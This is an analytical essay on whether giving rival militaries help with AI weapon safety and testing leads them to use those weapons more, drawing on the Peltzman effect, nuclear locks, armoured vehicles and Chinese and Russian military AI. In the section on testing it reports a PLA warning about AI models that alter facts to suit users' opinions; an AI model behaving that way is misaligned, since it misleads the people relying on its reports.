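In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman compared road deaths with his estimate of how many there would have been without these rules, and concluded that drivers had probably taken more risks since the rules came in. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalled finding that accidents had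 become more frequent but less harmful, so the number of drivers killed stayed the same.

Other researchers soon disputed this. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. According to Robertson, Peltzman claimed that extra deaths outside the car, such as those of pedestrians, cancelled out this gain. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers did take some extra risks, but that the direct benefits of the safety devices seemed much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no sign of the effect.

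Most early tests used totals for whole countries, states or cities, which don't show who was driving the safer cars. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, instead followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996. In a simplified form of their model, an airbag changes the chance of an accident of a given severity by

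β₁ + β₂ × β₃

β₁ is the airbag's effect if people drive as before, β₃ is how much faster they drive because they have one, and β₂ is how much each increase in speed adds to the risk. The same sum works for the drones. At unchanged use, the abort command prevents 3 accidents a year. If commanders then add 10,000 hours, and each 10,000 hours brings 1 accident, the net change is −3 + 1 × 1 = −2, which takes the force from 4 accidents to 2.

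Winston and colleagues couldn't measure speed, so they estimated only the total effect of airbags and antilock brakes on collisions and injuries. Neither device had a statistically significant effect, and they inferred that drivers had used the added safety to make faster trips. This is weak evidence about airbags, because the sample included only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, too few to reliably detect the 20 per cent cut in injuries that engineers had expected. The result for antilock brakes is more informative because the sample included about 630 lesser collisions, though another explanation may be that some drivers used the brakes wrongly.

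They also found that cautious drivers were more likely to buy the safer cars, which can make a safety device look more effective than it is. Similarly, an armed force that accepts a rival's safety advice may already be unusually careful, so a low accident rate afterwards would not prove that the advice had worked.

Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says the remaining debate is about how large the effect is in particular cases. The research as a whole suggests that drivers often offset part of a safety gain by taking more risks, but rarely all of it. Commanders might offset more, because taking risks might win them a battle, which is a larger reward than the few minutes a driver saves.

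### Nuclear locks and readiness

When the United States was considering whether to tell the Soviet Union about its coded locks in the early 1960s, some American officials feared the locks would let Soviet leaders put their whole missile force on alert in a crisis. A government that does not fully trust its crews has a reason to keep some missiles off alert, and locks weaken that reason.

The political scientist Peter Feaver raised a similar concern about new nuclear states. Some stored their weapons disassembled, so a thief or a rebellious officer would have to collect and assemble the parts before using one. Feaver warned that a state with locks on its weapons might give up this practice. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *More Will Be Worse* that safety problems would stay largely dormant until new nuclear states deployed fully assembled weapons, and would then probably emerge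 quickly. Sagan thought the United States should share good practice, technology and experience with such states, but doubted that this would work, because of how military organisations behave.

A lock's effect on total risk depends heavily on how the state receiving it responds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state assembles its weapons only in crises, for 10 days a year, and each of those days carries one unit of risk that someone will use a weapon without permission. A lock cuts the daily risk to a tenth of a unit.

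| What the state does | Days assembled per year | Risk per day | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no locks and assembles weapons in crises | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Has locks and still assembles weapons only in crises | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Has locks and keeps weapons assembled all year | 365 | 0.1 | 36.5 |

The lock removes nine-tenths of the risk if the state handles its weapons as it did before. But if the state decides to keep its weapons assembled because of the lock, the risk more than triples, and the state's enemies face weapons that are always ready.

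The usual reply in Pakistan's case was that it would assemble its weapons in a crisis anyway and would need locks then. Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini (2002), in *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan*, report what officials and experts told them on a visit. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the military body in charge of nuclear planning, said that Pakistan had no permissive action links (PALs) and relied on a rule that three people must agree to any procedure involving the weapons. President Musharraf had said that Pakistan kept its weapons disassembled, but Kidwai said that it could assemble them "very quickly". Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini thought this raised serious questions about control in a crisis and saw it as a good subject for international cooperation.

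Some of the Pakistani experts they met made an argument close to Feaver's. They thought PALs were unnecessary as long as the weapons stayed disassembled, and that other countries might take installing them as a sign that Pakistan was preparing to react faster. PALs could therefore alarm a rival even if the state installing them had no such plan.

Later accounts suggest that strategy influenced the readiness of Pakistan's weapons more than locks did. According to a Belfer Center summary of research, Pakistan passes nuclear weapons to the military units that would use them, so that its threat to use them first remains credible even if an attack destroys its leadership. Robust PALs are therefore unlikely, according to the summary. Kidwai had told the visitors in 2002 that Pakistan did not plan to delegate authority, so the sources don't fully agree. But if the summary is right, Pakistan became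 more ready without the locks that were supposed to encourage it. A July 2026 article in South Asian Voices warned that India, too, might stop relying on keeping warheads apart from missiles if a crisis with Pakistan escalated quickly. The pressure it describes comes from rivals' growing readiness, not from better safety devices.

American crews have also made weapons more ready to fire without being given any new safety device. Sagan recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at a Montana base seriously violated safety rules by rigging their Minuteman missiles so that the officers could launch them on their own. Someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. A lock with its code held elsewhere might have stopped the officers. These cases don't show what Pakistan would have done with American locks, but they weaken the argument that a lack of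 locks would keep a frightened state from preparing its weapons.

### Armoured vehicles and military AI

The closest measured military case is that of American armoured vehicles. During its wars after 2001, the US Army replaced many of its light vehicles, which cost about $50,000 each, with medium ones at $170,000, and then replaced many of those with heavy ones at $600,000. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2011) compared deaths across battalions month by month over almost six years. The medium vehicles reduced deaths in infantry units, but switching to heavy ones led to little further reduction.

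The heavy vehicles clearly protected people better when a bomb went off. But Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, suggest that soldiers in safer vehicles may have become more willing to take risks, and that insurgents may have switched to attacking soldiers on foot. The paper has better evidence that tank and cavalry units used their wheeled vehicles more and their tanks less when they received the heavy vehicles, although tanks have more firepower. The earlier study found that this kind of switch increased deaths in those units.

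This is only partial evidence of risk compensation, because Rohlfs and Sullivan measured which vehicles units used but not how much risk soldiers were willing to take. The heavy vehicles also arrived in a relatively safe period, when there were fewer deaths to prevent. Gayl (2013), in *Incomplete Rohlfs--Sullivan Analysis of the Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*, objected that the study had not accounted for the cause of each death or compared survival across vehicle types. Rohlfs and Sullivan replied that counting deaths per attack would miss any change in where and how often attacks happened. Their data don't cover mission success, so the study can't show what the army gained if soldiers did take more risks. That gain would be the main worry for a state deciding whether to help a rival.

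There is little direct evidence that better identification, collision avoidance or abort functions lead forces to use AI weapons more widely or supervise them less. The claim rests mainly on analogies like these and on theoretical models. A good test would need flight logs from units that received the same function at different times, showing how long the drones flew, how close they came to the enemy, and how many each operator watched. Armed forces have little reason to publish such logs.

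An increase in use after a safety improvement wouldn't prove that the improvement caused it, because forces also take more risk for other reasons. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an AI arms race is already leading armed forces to accept weaker safety thresholds. If they are right, commanders would be taking more risk with systems that had not become safer.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

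Competition probably increases the extra risk that forces take when their weapons become safer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reviews experiments in which people often took greater risks when doing so improved their position relative to others, when they had little chance of winning, or when the winner took most of the prize. A force that is losing a war meets all three conditions. A commander might use a collision-avoidance system to lose fewer drones in peacetime, but to fly them in tighter groups at night in wartime.

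Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model of companies competing to build AI. In the model, a safety breakthrough lets each company build a more powerful and riskier system, and competition can cancel the whole safety benefit. Risk rises above its original level only under restrictive assumptions that the model's developers think unlikely to hold in practice. A breakthrough helps more if companies already ignore safety and have pushed performance as far as they can, because they cannot take more risk. If companies are somewhat careful, only large safety improvements are sure to help.

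If armed forces behave in the same way, a reckless rival may be a better candidate for help than a cautious one. Suppose the reckless rival's commanders don't worry about hitting ambulances and already fly every drone as much as they can. A tool that prevents such strikes would save lives without adding flights. Cautious commanders who had kept their drones away from towns to protect civilians might start sending them there once they had the tool. However, commanders who don't care about ambulances may not bother to install it.

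The size of the safety gain matters for the same reason. If a force has only enough operators to double its flying, a function that cuts the accident rate by 75% will at least halve the number of accidents. A function that cuts the rate by only 25% could easily leave the force with more accidents than before.

Assurance can also change how much commanders use a weapon without changing the weapon itself, because they learn how often it has accidents. Suppose they will accept 4 accidents a year, believe that their drones have 4 per 10,000 hours, and therefore plan to fly 10,000 hours. If tests show that the true rate is 2, they can fly 20,000 hours, which raises the expected number of accidents from 2 to 4. If tests show that it is 8, they will cut flying to 5,000 hours, which lowers the expected number from 8 to 4. Teaching a rival to test its drones would therefore lead its commanders to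 fly them more if they had overestimated the accident rate and less if they had underestimated it.

The giver can also choose measures that don't easily lead to more use of the weapons. For example, a peacetime rule that keeps armed drones away from a border gives commanders no new reason to fly them. If the giver offers an abort command instead, it could ask the recipient to accept such a rule in return.

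The effect depends most on whether fear of accidents was limiting use. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing over a technology whose accidents could hurt both. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Safety help could remove its reason for holding back. But if a force is already flying its drones as much as its batteries, operators and radio links allow, adding an abort command will reduce accidents and add few flights. The side giving the help can get some idea of which case applies by watching what the rival does after a serious accident. If commanders ground every drone of that type for months, fear of another accident is probably limiting their use, and a safety fix would put those drones back in the air.

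## Is unreliability what holds back a lagging military's use of AI?

Fear of accidents is one of several things that can keep AI weapons out of service. A force also needs data to train its models, chips to run them, radio links that survive jamming, people who can operate the systems and commanders willing to rely on them. Help with testing will do little for the military strength of a rival that has too few chips to field many more systems, but it could put thousands of drones into service if all the rival lacks is a way to find out whether they work.

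### The scarcest input

Suppose a force needs seven inputs to use AI: data, chips, models, communications, trained people, command trust and testing. Give each an invented score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the force has as much as it can use. One way to combine the scores is to let the scarcest input set the result:

use of AI = min(data, chips, models, communications, people, trust, testing)

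A force with 100 drones and 40 radios can fly only 40 drones, and buying 50 more drones wouldn't let it fly any more. Radios are its binding constraint, the one shortage that limits the result. Another way to combine the scores is to multiply them, as in the earlier calculation of a drone's chance of a hit from its readiness, recognition and guidance. In the table, a giver's help raises each force's testing score by half.

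| | Data | Testing, before and after the help | Each of the other five inputs | Gain if the scarcest input sets the result | Gain if the inputs multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force A | 0.4 | 0.6, then 0.9 | 0.8 | None | 50% |
| Force B | 0.5 | 0.4, then 0.6 | 0.8 | 25% | 50% |
| Force C | 0.8 | 0.4, then 0.6 | 0.8 | 50% | 50% |

If the scarcest input sets the limit, better testing doesn't help Force A, which is short of data, and it helps Force B only until data becomes the new limit. If the inputs multiply together instead, all three forces gain 50 per cent, and the giver can't rely on a shortage of something else to make its help harmless.

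Each rule is partly right. A drone without a chip that can run its model can't use AI, whatever its test results. But a test that shows engineers which pictures to collect next helps them get more use out of scarce data, so Force A would probably gain something.

Testing also affects trust. If commanders distrust a drone because nobody has shown them how often it fails, help with testing improves both the drone's reliability and their trust in it. But test results may not persuade commanders whose superiors punish anyone whose drone makes a mistake.

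### What Chinese experts have complained about

American writers on this subject discuss China more than any other rival. Several studies have tried to identify what China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), lack by reading what Chinese officers, engineers and academics write about them. CSET published one such study, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, in 2020. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read 130 journal articles and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues reviewed more recent writing for RAND in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

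| Study | What it read | Main obstacles other than testing | Is testing a main obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58 articles, 2016 to 2020 | Data, staff with technical skills and security clearances, high-end chips | No |
| Bresnick | 59 articles, 2020 to 2022 | Trustworthy AI, data, network security, sensors, communications, standards | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles, January 2024 to July 2025 | Data and algorithms, officers' understanding of AI, new weaknesses that AI brings | No |

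All three studies found a shortage of data. In Bresnick's articles, authors from a naval academy complained that the armed forces kept some data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war for over four decades and that its exercises were smaller and less intense than real combat. Some doubted that anyone could label battlefield data correctly when the enemy was trying to deceive them.

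The complaints about testing were that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter, that trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that China had no agreed standards for them. A country sharing its assurance knowledge could easily supply standards, but the United States has already published many of its own. The sharing country could do much less about the expense, and American testers can't test every situation either.

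A shortage of data also limits testing, because testers need realistic examples that the model hasn't seen. Some of the writers Bresnick studied wanted China to build standard datasets for testing AI-guided missiles. If the PLA's testers mainly lack combat data, teaching them statistical methods will help little. Giving them test data would ease the shortage, but the PLA could also train models on it.

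### Why complaints are weak evidence

None of this shows which shortage most limits the military's use of AI. Bresnick describes the obstacles without counting how many articles named each, and an obstacle that many authors mention may be less limiting than one that few mention. The study also leaves out workforce problems, which CSET had found to be one of the three main obstacles, so we can't use it to judge whether people are scarcer than tests.

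The way Bresnick chose articles may also have favoured writers who worry about unreliable AI. He searched for AI together with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", and people who write about strategic stability have more reason than most to worry about unreliable machines. Bresnick also counted recommendations as evidence of shortcomings, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, but an engineer may recommend a new test centre because they want to run it, rather than because current testing is inadequate.

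Many of the authors don't work for the PLA and may not know what it has. Those who do know are unlikely to publish it, and censors may remove what they publish. CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated figures, so their sense of being behind is not a good measure of the actual gap.

A list of obstacles might also omit testing because few projects have got far enough to need it, rather than because testing is adequate. An engineer with no data and no working model has little reason to complain about test ranges. Better evidence on whether unreliability holds a military back would be finished weapons that passed factory trials but stayed in storage because commanders would not accept them. None of the three studies reports such a case.

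### What the PLA has been buying

Procurement records are better evidence because they show what the PLA was prepared to pay for. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted tools for choosing targets, detecting ships, combining data from different sensors and controlling more than 80 aircraft at once. Many requests had small budgets and gave suppliers only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out prototypes. The records don't show which products worked or entered service. CSET also found 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in the same two years, which indicates that many of the PLA's plans went beyond a request.

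Some buyers specified performance that a supplier would have to demonstrate. For example, some wanted cameras that could identify a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97 per cent accuracy and had an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. A tester would need about 30 million trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low. A buyer who sets a deadline of a few months either has a very large collection of recorded faces or doesn't expect to verify the rate.

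Models have become much easier to get since the work Bresnick reviewed was written. A report by two committees of the US House of Representatives found that the PLA had sought servers able to run the Chinese commercial models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the PLA has also explored using commercial models on isolated networks to write software and run AI agents.

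Chinese military researchers have also learned from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports evidence of this from more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The resulting models are smaller and can run on local computers, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). Distillation therefore lets researchers do more with scarce chips, as well as giving them better models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a later review of more than 300 documents, which found Chinese organisations using distillation to offset tighter American limits on chip sales.

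Chips are still scarce enough that the PLA and its suppliers look abroad for them. Probasco and colleagues found the PLA seeking advanced chips designed in the United States. At least seven university laboratories that support the PLA were trying to get modern Nvidia chips, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. But recognising a tank from a drone takes far less computing power than training a leading language model, so the shortage probably limits some military uses much more than others.

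As models become easier to get, testing is more likely to become the scarcest input. A PLA unit that installs a commercial model it didn't build may not know how the model fails. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the PLA's official newspaper warned of a "severe threat" from models that alter facts to suit the user's opinions. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that in July Xi Jinping called for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation". This shows testing is a priority, though Xi also called for better training and integration in the same speech.

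This creates a delayed risk for the giver, which can't take the knowledge back once the shortage that made it harmless ends. Suppose the giver helps Force A, whose data score is 0.4, and sees no effect because data is the scarcest input. Two years later, Force A has found more data and its data score is 0.7. The help now lets it reach 0.7 instead of the 0.6 to which testing would have limited it, a gain of 17 per cent.

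### Using technology and copying it

A country can invent good AI and still use it in few places. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding, whose study of nuclear safety help appears above, distinguishes a state's ability to produce new technology from its ability to spread it through many kinds of work. Ding argues that China is weaker at spreading AI, and points to its limited adoption of earlier information technology, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. The argument concerns the whole economy, and an army can order its units to adopt a system more easily than a government can order every small factory to do so. But the army still needs technicians to maintain the system. If it has too few, a manual that ordinary staff can follow may be more useful than a new test, because it reduces the need for scarce experts.

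The PLA's commanders could limit its use of AI more than its technicians do. The PLA's newspaper published 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 insisting that a human commander has the final authority over AI (Lim 2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). Xi has removed five of the six officers he appointed to the top military commission in 2022, and Lim thinks the PLA is turning to AI partly to make up for commanders Xi doesn't trust. Probasco and colleagues also think the PLA wants AI advice to compensate for weak officers. If they are right, distrust of officers could push the PLA to use AI before anyone has shown that the AI is reliable.

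Political pressure can spoil the tests too. According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary of Lim's article, such pressure distorts the data that China's military AI depends on. If officers report that every exercise went well, even an excellent test method will give wrong results, and the method's foreign provider can't fix that.

A different argument makes testing look more valuable. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, dispute the common view that a country which starts late can catch up cheaply by copying. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China struggled to match American fighter aircraft, even though it could study them through espionage. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to the growing complexity of weapons. In *War on the Rocks*, they add that modern weapons need years of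 exhausting testing and refinement, because tiny mistakes can make a whole system fail or leave it open to countermeasures.

On this view, someone who steals a fighter's design still doesn't know what went wrong during its development and how engineers fixed it. Assurance findings contain much of that knowledge, so sharing them could remove one of the main barriers to copying. The barrier is lower for AI models, because a researcher can use distillation to copy much of what a model does by collecting its answers. The barrier is probably still high for a complete drone, whose camera, radio, engine and model have to work together in the cold, under jamming and after months in storage. Help with testing the whole drone could therefore be more useful to a copier than help with testing the model alone.

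### Russia and the war in Ukraine

Russia has been using drones in a large war, so it has had less reason than China to wait for good test results. Most drones in the war are still flown by hand and don't coordinate with one another, according to Wang and colleagues. This could mean that AI guidance isn't reliable enough, but it could also mean that pilots are cheaper than onboard computers or better at finding hidden targets.

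Jamming is a more obvious limit, because a pilot who loses the radio link loses control of the drone. An AI-guided drone that can recognise its target can finish the attack without a link. Both armies have also used drones steered through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. The cable makes up for the shortage of secure communications without requiring anyone to trust an AI.

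A force at war will compare an unreliable AI with what it would otherwise use, not with a safety standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hand-flown drones hit their targets 50 per cent of the time when the link works and 10 per cent of the time under jamming, while AI-guided drones hit 30 per cent of the time in either case. If a share j of flights meets jamming, the two are equally good when

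50 × (1 − j) + 10 × j = 30, so j = 0.5

If jammers affect more than half of all flights, the force should prefer the AI drone even though it misses 7 targets in 10. This calculation leaves out strikes on the wrong targets, and a commander under pressure may also overlook them.

Militaries have fielded systems that don't work well before. Russia did so with ground robots in Syria, though it may have meant that partly as a trial. The United States used Project Maven to support Ukrainian forces even though Maven had trouble recognising tanks. Maven suggests targets to people, who can check them, so its users could tolerate more mistakes than they could in a drone that attacks without a communications link.

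War also provides test results. A force that launches hundreds of drones a day learns within a week which ones fail under jamming or in snow, so foreign help with testing would save it little time. China's military hasn't fought a war for four decades and lacks such results, so the same help could improve its capability more than Russia's, even if Russian drones were less reliable.

### Forces that wait and forces that don't

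Assurance help can improve the performance of any force's AI drones, but it leads a force to deploy them only if the force was waiting for them to be reliable. Suppose two forces each have 100 chances to attack a tank, and each would hit 40 times with hand-flown drones. The cautious force won't field an AI drone until tests show that it would hit at least 70 times, while the other fields any AI drone that would hit more than 40 times.

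| What the help does | Extra hits for the force that doesn't wait | Extra hits for the force that waits |
|---|---|---|
| Improves the AI drone from 60 hits to 65 | 5 | 0 |
| Improves it from 60 hits to 75 | 15 | 35 |
| Shows that an untested drone already makes 75 hits | 0 | 35 |

In the middle row, 15 of the cautious force's 35 extra hits come from the better drone and 20 come from replacing its hand-flown drones with AI ones. In the last row, the help doesn't improve the drone, but the cautious force still gets 35 more hits because it now knows the drone is good enough. A giver that measured only the change in the drone would find no uplift in that row.

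The safety benefit, by contrast, goes to the force that doesn't wait. Suppose that in the middle row the help also cuts the AI drone's wrong strikes from 10 to 4, while hand-flown drones make 3. The force that doesn't wait makes 6 fewer wrong strikes. The cautious force makes 1 more, because it replaces hand-flown drones with AI drones it had kept on the ground. Any safety gain can lead a force to use a weapon more, but this increase comes from the cautious force fielding a weapon it had not used before.

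The evidence on which kind of force China has is mixed. Many of the experts Bresnick read had misgivings about using untrustworthy AI in combat. An American analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* also thought that Chinese policymakers were wary of adopting generative AI without careful testing. The PLA's logistics units already use AI in their warehouses, while Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of AI that speeds up combat decisions or lets many drones cooperate. We would expect this pattern if the PLA accepted imperfect AI only where mistakes do little harm, but also if its combat systems didn't work yet or were kept secret.

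China's peacetime caution may not last in a war. If China lowered its standard in the first week, it would field the 60-hit drone with or without help, and the help would add 15 hits instead of 35. The help would have mattered more before the war, because the PLA would have bought the drones, trained their crews and learned how to use them together. Without it, the PLA would have to do all of that at once after the fighting started.
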